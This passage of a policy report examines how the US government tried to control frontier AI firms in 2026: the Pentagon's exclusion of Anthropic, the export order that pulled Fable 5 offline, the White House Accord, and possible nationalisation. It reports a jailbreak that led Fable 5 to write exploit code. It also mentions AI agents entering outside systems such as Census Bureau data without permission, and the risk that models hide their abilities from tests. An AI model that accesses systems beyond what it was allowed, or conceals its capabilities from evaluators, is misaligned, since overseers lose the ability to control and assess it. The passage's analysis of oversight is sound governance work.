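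A government can decide what its forces do, but that doesn't entitle it to any particular company's help. Anthropic knew more than the department about where Claude was likely to fail, and considered it unsuitable for two jobs. It had disclosed these limits from the beginning, and the department had worked within them for two years. If officials no longer liked the terms, they could let the contract end and buy from someone else. They went further when they called the company a security risk, because they were also telling other customers that dealing with Anthropic could be dangerous for them.

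The department should not have to rely on a model whose terms it cannot accept, and Anthropic did not dispute that when it offered to help with a handover. That is a reason to end the contract, but it does little to justify a boycott.

It also leaves the limits undecided. An "all lawful uses" term rules out only what the law already prohibits, and Amodei complained that the law had not caught up. Rozenshtein argues that Congress should write the rules for military AI. Legislation would answer the department's objection to a private veto and might give Anthropic much of what it wanted, but it would take longer than a contract negotiation.

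### What exclusion achieved

The Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week of the orders, and the National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work that used them. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. The company told the court that if the measures stood, it could lose between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and its 2026 revenue could fall by several billion dollars.

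Anthropic, however, could lose the Pentagon's business and keep its terms because it had millions of other customers. It also raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, which Adevărul calls the largest such sale ever. The division that built the Apollo spacecraft had almost no customers besides the government, and would probably not have survived a ban like this.

The sanction also affected the department and its suppliers. Contractors had to find out whether other companies' software had Claude built into it. The rules prohibit using Claude "as part of the performance of" a contract, but it is unclear whether this covers, for example, accounting software that includes Claude. Some contractors may stop using Anthropic's products entirely to be safe.

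The military still used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting. Other parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newer technology. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on Mythos, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it.

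On 20 November Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. He said the Pentagon was no longer using Claude for "war activities" and complained that the company's terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management. Those restrictions go well beyond the two prohibitions in the California record, so he was either describing other terms or reading those prohibitions very broadly.

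### The terms that rivals accepted

Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors to choose from. By late February, other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had also accepted them for classified work, according to Rozenshtein. OpenAI announced its own agreement within hours of the break with Anthropic.

It is less clear whether OpenAI gave the department everything that Anthropic had refused. In an internal memo that the press obtained, Amodei dismissed a "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater". He was writing about a competitor on the day he lost the customer, so his opinion is weak evidence about the deal. But if OpenAI supplied such a layer, the department may have accepted some technical limits while insisting that the contract contain none.

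The department found suppliers willing to sign, but their models may not be as good as Claude. Its use of Claude during the Iran war suggests that it had no ready substitute at first. By November it had stopped using Claude for military operations, though officials have not said how well the replacements work.

| Test | While the department used Claude | After the exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Limited by two contract terms. | Complete over whether to buy, but none over how Anthropic trains its models. |
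| Information | Good on its own use of Claude, limited on why the model behaved as it did. | The same difficulty with any other supplier's model. |
| Competence | The department and its cloud suppliers tested each model. | It has to test the replacements just as carefully. |
| Custody | Claude ran on systems that Anthropic could not reach. | The department had to remove its copies. |
| Replaceability | Poor at first, despite Hegseth's claim. | Better on contract terms. The quality of the substitutes is unknown. |
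| Usable sanctions | It could end the contract, at the cost of losing Claude. | Exclusion was usable but did not make Anthropic change its terms. |

xAI's place among the replacements creates a different risk. It belongs to SpaceX, so the department now relies on Musk's company for classified AI as well as for launches and satellite communications. A model running on the department's own systems would be harder for him to restrict than a satellite network, but a government that objected to one chief executive's limits has become more dependent on another.

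## Who decides when an AI model is released: Fable 5 and the White House Accord

The Department of War could stop buying from Anthropic, but it could not make the company change Claude. In June 2026 the Commerce Department went further and used export law to issue an order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, from every customer in the world. Officials lifted the restrictions 18 days later. The government owned no part of Anthropic, and no federal law requires a company to get approval before it releases an AI model.

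### The June executive order

President Trump had signed an executive order on AI security on 2 June. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework with three main parts:

- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government networks, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The decision depends on classified tests of the model's hacking ability.
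- A developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of important systems such as power grids.

A May draft had allowed up to 90 days of government access, and some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

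The order states that nothing in the relevant section authorises compulsory licensing or approval before release. But it preserves departments' existing powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of them.

Officials finished the framework in early August. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it applies to closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, but does not clearly define either condition. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at a White House meeting had agreed to the framework. Officials had still not published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so a company that had not attended the meeting could not check whether the rules would cover its next model.

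### From launch to withdrawal

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look dangerous. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of organisations, for finding and repairing weaknesses in software.

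Amazon researchers soon found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Amazon told Anthropic about this promptly. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. In Axios's account, *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called officials that night to share its report, and at least five other companies also contacted the administration.

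On 12 June officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5:21 p.m. the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. It could face civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The rule covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had shut everyone out by about 10 p.m.

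Officials were worried about Mythos before Amazon's warning. Some weeks earlier, they had threatened export controls because Anthropic had given an earlier version to a foreign telecoms company they suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the lab quickly cut off that company's access. Herrera and Nolan also cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. Amazon's warning may therefore have given officials an opportunity to do what some of them already wanted.

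### What the two sides dispute

| Question | Anthropic's side | The administration's side |
|---|---|---|
| Did the government agree to the launch? | It gave explicit approval. | Anthropic failed to "honor" the June executive order. |
| How serious was the jailbreak? | It exposed minor flaws that other models could also find. | It could make a cyber weapon work, according to David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser. |
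| Did Anthropic refuse to deal with it? | No, according to a source close to the company. | Yes. It would neither fix the problem nor withdraw the model. |

The claims about the launch come from Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), which relies heavily on unnamed officials. A source close to Anthropic had earlier made a weaker claim to Axios, that the company had notified the government several times and it had not objected. The complaint about the executive order is also hard to accept as stated, because the order was voluntary and officials had not yet designed the framework.

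Anthropic has published much more evidence on how serious the jailbreak was. It reported that all eight other models it tested, including one of its own small models and a Chinese company's Kimi K2.7, could write the same code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic also showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who thought the government's response was out of proportion to the findings. Anthropic ran the tests itself and chose to consult her, so neither is an independent check. But Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that Lutnick's letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had given the company only verbal evidence. Officials may have had classified information, which outsiders could not judge.

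### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick's order was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can use to tell one company, privately and immediately, that it needs a licence to export something. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Under its "deemed export" rule, it also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country.

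But someone who uses Fable 5 over the internet does not receive the model. They send a prompt and get an answer, while the model weights stay on the servers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department decided in 2016 that "potential access" to a technology is not a release of it, and that it has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also relied on a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to foreigners from every country.

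The government could reply that users can copy a model without seeing its weights. In a process called distillation, they ask it a huge number of questions and train their own model on the answers. Anthropic had often accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard essay answers that engineers can similarly sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, but the deemed-export rule still does not cover finished programs.

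In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the order more plausible than the Department of War's attempt to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. A model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contain information someone needs to develop hacking tools. That would support a ban on dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate, which was the disputed point. He also noted that in January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because members thought existing law did not cover it.

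On 23 June another company, Legion Legaltech, sued over the order. The government lifted the controls a week later, which left little time for a court to rule on it. Anthropic had already complied on the first evening, so the weakness of the legal argument for the order did not protect it. In February Anthropic had resisted a threat to use the Defense Production Act, which would have required its engineers to do work for the government. This order only required the company to stop, and officials could easily check whether it had.

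### The terms on which access returned

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was back the next day.

Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time. This also made Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. The company promised the government:

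- earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help test them;
- quick notice of serious jailbreaks and misuse;
- research teams and computing power for joint work on security;
- help in writing a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

Some of Anthropic's promises continued existing work, so not everything on the list was a new gain for the government. Anthropic made these promises publicly, but neither side published a binding agreement.

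Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. His statement is hard to reconcile with an executive order that disclaims any power to require approval.

### OpenAI agrees without an order

While Fable 5 was offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit access to its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed but said this was not how it preferred to release models. Quartz (2026) reports that about 20 partners got access at first and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government was approving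 them "customer by customer".

The administration lifted the limits in early July. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reports that a White House official then denied giving OpenAI a "green light", saying that no permission was necessary. That was probably right legally. But OpenAI had just seen its main rival lose its best product overnight, so it was unlikely to regard a request from the same administration as optional.

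### Cloud providers as a point of control

Amazon had several interests in the Fable 5 affair. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and its cloud business, Amazon Web Services, supplies Anthropic with computing power and sells access to its models. Amazon was also one of the first companies to use Mythos. Amazon declined to discuss its talks with officials, so it is unclear whether Jassy wanted or expected export controls. He also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models.

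The Cairo Review suggests that cloud providers could become "quasi-regulators" of AI. Most developers depend on a few companies with enough data centres to run their models for millions of customers. Those companies can test the models, notice some kinds of misuse and, as far as their contracts allow, stop selling access. A government that persuaded three or four of them to act could restrict a model without ordering its developer to do so. In June, however, Amazon's known role was to supply information. Approved customers could also reach GPT-5.6 through several routes, including Amazon's Bedrock service.

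Cloud companies may come under the same pressure. The law firm Mayer Brown warned in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Lutnick's letter had created uncertainty for them. If answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, a cloud company that sells access to the model might need a licence too.

### What the government can test

The government's main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. In May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. It looks for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none, so its staff can see what a model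 could do if someone bypassed the safeguards. It can also test models in classified settings.

This gives the government better technical information than the Coast Guard had about its patrol boats. But the agreements are voluntary, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* notes that CAISI has no permanent legal standing. White House officials forced out one director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic, but an agency that wants good evaluators will often have to hire them from the companies it evaluates.

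CAISI mostly sees what developers bring to it, and has no general right to enter a company, watch a model during training or inspect records of how employees use it before release. Testing can also miss things. Anthropic said that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and others had spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch, yet Amazon found its technique within days. By Anthropic's account, CAISI later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong. If so, the government's experts had a higher opinion of Fable 5 than the officials who had forced it offline.

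### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the executives as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest cloud providers, are not on the list.

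The two-page document describes four layers of checks inside and outside each company:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, so that it does not, for example, break into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

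The accord creates no new legal duties, so a company that ignored it would break its commitment without breaking the law. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Vice President Vance presented it as working with the industry instead of regulating it, according to Robles (2026) in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

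An external auditor is a stronger check than the government had at Y-12, where officials relied on the operator to check its own work. But the company hires the auditor, and the reports go to the company's board. Musk controls SpaceX, which owns xAI, so it would be hard for a committee there to be independent of him. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the country should require evidence that others can verify before accepting AI systems, rather than rely on faith in institutions.

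Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Gizmodo reported that he had chosen Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Trump can have the force coordinate powers that departments already hold, but only Congress could give it a new power to block model releases.

Members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December to set deadlines. According to the White House statement reported by CNA (2026), the companies agreed to do three things by 31 December 2026: form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for introducing internal controls. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by the same day. A company could therefore hire its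 auditor a month before setting the standards the auditor would apply.

### Approval in practice, or dependence on companies?

On one reading of these events, the government already approves releases informally. A person familiar with the Fable 5 order called it "a de-facto licensing regime" in Axios, and an official said any model at the level of Mythos or above would have to go through the administration. The Cairo Review reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect early access and regular consultation before a major launch.

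The order of events supports this reading. Anthropic refused an informal request to withdraw Fable 5 and did so only after the government issued a legal order. Thirteen days later, OpenAI accepted a request without a legal order. Informal pressure worked much better once a company had seen that an order could follow, but it may work less well if a court rules that using a model is not an export.

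On the other reading, the state depends on what companies tell it. The government acted against Fable 5 after a warning from Amazon, although government staff had already tested the model. The summer's incidents, in which AI agents entered outside computer systems without permission, also support this reading, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disclosed them. According to Nextgov, OpenAI made the announcement even when its agents had reached data at the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Officials may have heard about the incidents before the public did, but the companies seem to have learned of them first.

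Each reading is right, but about different decisions. The government can stop a launch it knows about, and has shown it can do so within a day. It is much less able to discover a danger on its own, particularly one that appears inside a company before any launch. The accord addresses that weakness only indirectly, because an auditor may find problems but the accord doesn't require the auditor to tell the government.

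| Test | Model releases in summer 2026 | What the accord adds |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Strong in practice, on a doubtful legal basis. | No new legal power. |
| Information | Good on models that companies submit for testing, poor on what happens inside the companies. | More checks, but the reports go to company boards. |
| Competence | CAISI and the NSA can test models, but officials may act without following their advice. | Outside auditors, if companies choose good ones. |
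| Custody | Developers and cloud providers hold the models. | No change. |
| Replaceability | Fairly good. Several American companies make advanced models. | No change. |
| Usable sanctions | Export controls work quickly but also take the model away from American users. | None of its own. |

### The case for a release law

In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic supported giving the government the power to block releases, provided that Congress created a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Rozenshtein also wants Congress to set standards and a defined procedure, under which officials would have to explain their findings and a company could challenge them.

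The administration can reply that a dangerous jailbreak might do its damage before a formal hearing. The June order took effect within hours. A law could work as quickly if it let officials suspend a model immediately and required them to justify the decision to a court within a few days. Neither the order nor such a law would help with open models, because officials cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. According to Anthropic, one such model, Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws as Fable 5.

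## Whether nationalising AI companies would give the government control

In 2026 the US government forced one AI model off the market and excluded its maker from military work, but officials still saw little of what happened inside AI companies. Public ownership might remedy this, but no US government has taken over a leading AI developer. The evidence therefore consists of forecasts, a few months of milder government pressure on AI companies, and older projects that differ from AI in important ways.

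### Aschenbrenner's forecast

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024, allegedly for leaking information. That June he published a long online essay, which Fortune (2025) compares to the "Long Telegram", the diplomat George Kennan's warning to American leaders about the Soviet Union.

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicted that by 2027 or 2028 there would be some form of government AI project to build superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people. The leading companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars. He expected officials to act slowly at first and then very fast, as they did with Covid in March 2020. He argued that a private company could not protect its model weights from Chinese spies, and that no chief executive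 should command a weapon as powerful as superintelligence.

He did not think this required literal nationalisation. The companies might stay private and deal with the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, perhaps through a joint venture with the government and the large cloud providers. He acknowledged that this would be an unusually private arrangement for a weapon of mass destruction, since companies that make parts for nuclear weapons never possess a complete weapon.

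The comparison with Lockheed suggests that the government could have little practical control. The Pentagon decides how many F-35s to buy, but its mechanics have had to ask contractors for part numbers. A joint venture on similar terms could leave the AI companies with the training code and most of the people who understand it, unless the government negotiated for more at the start.

No such project existed by December 2026, although the dates Aschenbrenner gave for one had not yet passed. Officials had instead relied on export law, purchasing rules and a voluntary accord.

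*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable* questions whether a technology's military importance leads the government to take it over. Every tank depends on electricity, yet private companies developed and spread it, and the government is only a customer. Explosives, steel and computing followed a similar path. These examples show that a government can stay militarily dominant without owning everything its forces need. But Aschenbrenner's argument depends heavily on the danger of theft, and an AI model, unlike a power station, can be stolen by copying a file.

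### The soft nationalisation forecast

Other forecasters in 2024 expected soft nationalisation, in which the government would add controls one at a time as its worries grew and take over the companies only as a last resort. They listed 13 sets of policy levers in four groups. By late 2026, the government had used or discussed something similar in each group.

| Group | Levers | A similar step by late 2026 |
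|---|---|---|
| Management | Oversight of daily operations, direct management, joint projects | Anthropic engineers working inside the National Security Agency |
| Operations | Limits on development, customers, uses and computing power | The export order on Fable 5 |
| Security | Rules on staff, secrecy, hacking and the containment of models | The internal controls in the White House accord |
| Finance | Government shareholdings, special taxes or limits on profit | Talks about a stake in OpenAI |

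These forecasters distinguished owning AI companies from controlling them. The government mainly wants a say over matters such as cyberattacks, weapons and China's access to the technology, and it can get that without taking over the companies' chatbot businesses. Nationalisation would also be difficult because several developers belong to companies worth more than $1 trillion and share staff, data centres and products with the rest of the company. American politicians have also generally preferred private competition.

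Critics reply that these obstacles apply to a normal technology in normal times. A government that feared superintelligence enough would find the money and legal powers, and end up with full nationalisation or something very close to it. Defenders of the forecast answer that alarm would probably build over two to five years, and that officials would try the milder measures during that time and go further only if those failed.

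The two sides disagree mainly about what the government would do at a level of alarm that nobody has yet seen. The Cairo Review expects three stages before any seizure. The government would first demand information, then require its permission for some training and releases, and then bring the companies into classified work with priority access to chips and power. The Review names four events that could speed this up: a model that crosses a recognised danger threshold, a major advance that officials learn about too late, military dependence on AI, and a Chinese breakthrough.

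People in Washington were at least discussing nationalisation as a last resort. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn referred to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures", which The Cairo Review treats as contingency planning. When the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, Fortune's AI editor called the idea a sort of soft nationalisation of the company's production, according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*.

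### How often governments controlled past inventions

The US government controlled 7.7 of the 27.5 technologies on a list of important inventions from 1880 to 2023, which gives a rough base rate for forecasts like these. The counts are fractional because several organisations developed some of the technologies, such as the electronic computer, under different arrangements.

| Technologies | Under US government control | Share |
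|---|---|---|
| All | 7.7 of 27.5 | 28% |
| Invented during the world wars or Cold War | 5.37 of 15.5 | 35% |
| Invented in peacetime | 2.33 of 12 | 19% |
| Cost more than $1 billion, scaled to today's economy | 3 of 8 | 38% |
| Cost less | 4.7 of 19.5 | 24% |

The count classes a project as government-controlled if the government could make at least half of the important decisions about development and use just before the technology first succeeded. This includes joint projects with companies. The rule is sensible for counting, but some decisions matter more than others. A government that made nine out of ten decisions would not have much control if the tenth was whether to release the system.

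The sample is also very small. If the cases were independent random draws, which they are not, the 28 per cent would have a margin of error of about ±17 percentage points. The gap between wartime and peacetime cases is 15 points, slightly less than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. The wartime cases come almost entirely from one period, 1914 to 1991, when much else was different.

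Contractors completed only 1.67 of the technologies, or 6 per cent of the list. This figure depends on a doubtful decision to count people on the Manhattan Project as government workers, although DuPont, Union Carbide and other contractors operated its plants. Counting that one project as contractors' work would raise their share considerably and make the figure less discouraging for a project run by AI companies.

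At best, these numbers help to estimate whether the government will control advanced AI, but they are little help in judging whether buying the companies would give it control.

### What coercion could do to a laboratory

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, written after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began, the blogger jhallard argues that coercion could defeat its own purpose. The blogger, who spent a few years on the technical side of a leading AI developer, assumes that a determined government will find the legal power it needs and asks what it would get by using it.

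Unlike a steel mill, an AI developer has no reliable process to follow. Engineers often cannot explain why one training run works and another disappoints, and much of what they know is tacit. The most valuable researchers are hard to replace and could easily leave, because California law lets them join a competitor and many are rich enough to resign on principle. Meta hired top researchers from its rivals for tens of millions of dollars each, but it had not rejoined the leading developers when jhallard wrote.

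The argument follows an invented confrontation with Anthropic:

1. The government forces the company to supply an existing model on its terms. Within three months, competitors have something better.
2. It demands the newest model, finds that training has built refusals into the weights, and orders a version without them. Engineers obey, but they work shorter hours and write more memos to protect themselves. The job takes twice as long as usual.
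3. Three or four essential researchers leave within a month, probably starting with senior people who work on making models safe. The company has to reorganise its teams, which delays its other projects too.
4. Investors start to worry about seizure. The company struggles to raise money for the computing power it has already agreed to buy.
5. The government rescues it with loans and guarantees, and gets board seats and more classified work in return. Security clearances divide the staff.
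6. Customers notice that the product is falling behind and leave. The company loses their money and the usage data that helped it improve its models. The government now controls a company that is no longer in the lead.

### Testing the steps

It is plausible that AI models go out of date quickly. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), argued that developers recover much of a model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. But a commercially outdated model can still be useful to an army, and jhallard accepts that defence often values reliability more than the latest technology. The government could also demand every new version, so an old model would become a serious problem only if the company stopped cooperating or improving its models.

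Events in June 2026 count against the second step. After the export order took Fable 5 offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier and restored the model within three weeks. But the company badly wanted its product back, and the change strengthened its own safeguards. Engineers might work much more slowly if ordered to remove safeguards they had joined the company to build.

There is better evidence that researchers would leave a nationalised company. Anthropic exists because senior OpenAI employees resigned over safety, and Whittle and much of his team left Power Jets after the state took away the work they wanted to do. If the government seized only one company, researchers could move to a competitor within weeks, but fewer would probably leave if it seized them all, because they would have to leave the field or the country. They might also accept restrictions if they believed the emergency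 was real, as many scientists did during the Second World War.

The evidence on funding so far contradicts jhallard's scenario. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, after clashing with both the Pentagon and the Commerce Department. The court ruling in its favour may have reassured investors, and an actual seizure would frighten them much more. But in jhallard's account, a public quarrel and a few resignations are enough to start the financial decline.

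Losing foreign customers is a longer-term concern. The Cairo Review warns that sudden American restrictions make open models, especially Chinese ones, more attractive to buyers abroad, who can keep using a model they have downloaded whatever the US government decides.

Government involvement does not always slow a project down. Schriever's missile programme moved fast, unlike the later nuclear weapons complex. A nationalised AI company could resemble either, but government projects usually need more approvals as they get older.

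The last step also depends on who is competing. If the government took over every American developer, only foreign companies and open models could overtake them. In early 2026 jhallard put the American lead over China at about seven months. If a state project worked at half the previous speed while Chinese developers kept theirs, the lead would shrink by half a month every month and disappear in 14 months. With a 20 per cent slowdown, it would last almost three years. But Chinese developers may be learning from American models, legally or not. If tighter security slowed them as well, the lead would last longer, which is Aschenbrenner's main reason for wanting the government involved. Nobody has good figures for how much a state takeover would slow American developers or how much tighter security would slow Chinese ones.

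### If AI does most of the research

As jhallard points out, the argument weakens if companies need fewer researchers. AI developers are trying to automate their own work, starting with support jobs and programming. In early 2025, employees told Harris and Harris, two writers on AI security, that AI was already writing as much as half of one company's code. Choosing which experiment to run is harder to automate than writing code, so a small group of researchers might stay essential for a long time.

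An AI company that depends on 200 irreplaceable people can fall apart if the government pushes too hard. If its research were largely automated and it had 15 executives, it would be more like a defence contractor, and governments know how to put pressure on executives. In that case, jhallard suggests, the government could gain control by waiting. Waiting would require patience from politicians who may think a rival is about to win.

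Waiting to nationalise AI companies until AI systems can replace their researchers could make control easier to impose, because resignations would do less damage. It could also make control harder to exercise well, because researchers can tell officials what is going wrong. Without them, officials would get most of their information from a few executives, who might not fully understand the research themselves.

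### Two designs for a central project

For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists, many anonymously, and considered how a national project might work. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumes that the government has already taken direct control of development. She does not recommend this, but looks for ways to make the result safer.

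| Question | Harris and Harris | Hastings-Woodhouse |
|---|---|---|
| Who is in charge? | Probably the Energy Department, in partnership with the companies | The government, with a board of civilian technical experts |
| Where are the weights? | In new, remote data centres, encrypted except when in use | In data centres cut off from outside networks |
| Who approves training and use? | Several people for major decisions, but the number is left open | The board, before and after the main training and before any internal use |
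| Who can stop the work? | The project needs a way to halt development, with details to be settled | Any technical employee for a short time, or the president |
| Who checks the leaders? | Overseers who talk directly to researchers | Internal auditors, a separate risk team and a formal channel for dissent |

Keeping the weights in a guarded building would protect them from theft but would not determine who could use them. The government owned the uranium at Y-12, but contractors controlled the guards and cameras. An AI project would also need rules about who could copy the weights, change them or run them for a new purpose.

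Harris and Harris chose the Energy Department because it has experience with supercomputers, secure sites and nuclear materials. Most of the specialists they asked doubted that any department could run the project day to day. Harris and Harris would therefore limit the department to general supervision and close monitoring of security, the control of AI systems and the chain of command. The department is already supposed to do roughly this at its weapons plants, but officials there have often relied on contractors' self-assessments.

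The cost of AI development would also limit the government's role. The large technology companies expected to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, mostly for AI, which was equal to almost a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget. Harris and Harris would let private investors keep funding the work in return for a share of the profits, while the government paid for security and oversight. The investors would then have a reason to press for early release, even inside a national project.

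### Overruling a team that knows more

Officials could legally overrule the researchers under either design, but they would need a reason to think the researchers were wrong. Harris and Harris heard from dozens of people in government and industry that companies use their policy staff to filter what officials learn. Direct conversations with researchers would help if the officials understood the answers.

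Hiring such officials would be difficult. Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, dismisses the idea that the government can recruit leading experts just by offering more money. Hastings-Woodhouse would look for board members at independent safety organisations and at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, because the project might already employ most of the companies' experts. Few people are qualified, and general knowledge of machine learning is not enough. In a survey Hastings-Woodhouse cites, most of the 111 AI experts had never heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk.

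Her design partly avoids the problem by changing what happens when the board is unsure. In Aghion and Tirole's model, an uninformed superior approves what the subordinate proposes, but that is unwise if a bad proposal could be disastrous. Suppose a training run has a 99 per cent chance of being safe, and a failure would do 200 times as much harm as a success would do good. If a success counts as 1 unit of benefit, the expected benefit is 0.99 units and the expected harm is 2, so an official who cannot tell a safe run from a dangerous one should refuse.

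Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore require the technical team to prove that each step is safe and a large majority of the board to agree. She admits that nobody can yet prove this for models much more advanced than those of 2025, since a model might recognise a test and hide what it can do. She concludes that the project would probably have to pause.

A board can refuse without understanding everything, so refusal is a realistic form of control. It is limited, though, because it does not direct what researchers do next, and a board would find it hard to keep refusing in a race. Britain's Ministry of Defence started building its warhead facility before the designs were clear to meet a deadline, and fear of China would create much stronger pressure.

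### The danger of a few people in control

Nationalisation could give the government effective control and still be dangerous, because a small group might use the technology for its own ends. Harris and Harris warn that a political appointee on a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history.

Aschenbrenner argues that democratic governments already control weapons that could kill most of the population. He says courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained these governments, while special governance arrangements at AI companies failed their first test. He would also require the Senate to confirm the project's key officials.

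But one of his own footnotes weakens this answer. He says a chief executive with superintelligence would not need employees' cooperation to overthrow the government, because AI would already have replaced most of them. The same applies to a president, because officers can stop an illegal order only if the president needs them to carry it out.

Harris and Harris draw on the rules for nuclear weapons, such as requiring several people to approve a major action. They would also stop anyone from using a highly persuasive model alone, in case it manipulated that person. Nuclear rules are simpler, because an operator chooses only a target and whether to fire. People can ask an AI system for almost anything, so a project would have to decide which requests needed approval and find a way to check them.

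Hastings-Woodhouse does not cover the concentration of power in her proposals, but she limits the board to technical safety and leaves strategy to others. Having different people build, approve and use a model would make abuse harder, but this protection would be weak if the president could dismiss a board that refused him.

Leaving AI in private hands carries a similar danger, because chief executives are not elected. However, competing companies, the government that regulates them and the courts that restrain both can check one another's power. Merging the companies into a single national project would remove some of those checks.

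### Nationalisation by the six tests

| Test | What ownership of an AI company would change |
|---|---|
| Authority | A large gain. The government could appoint managers and stop training as well as releases. |
| Information | Full access to records, though officials would still need researchers to explain them. |
| Competence | No gain unless the researchers stayed or the government hired its own. |
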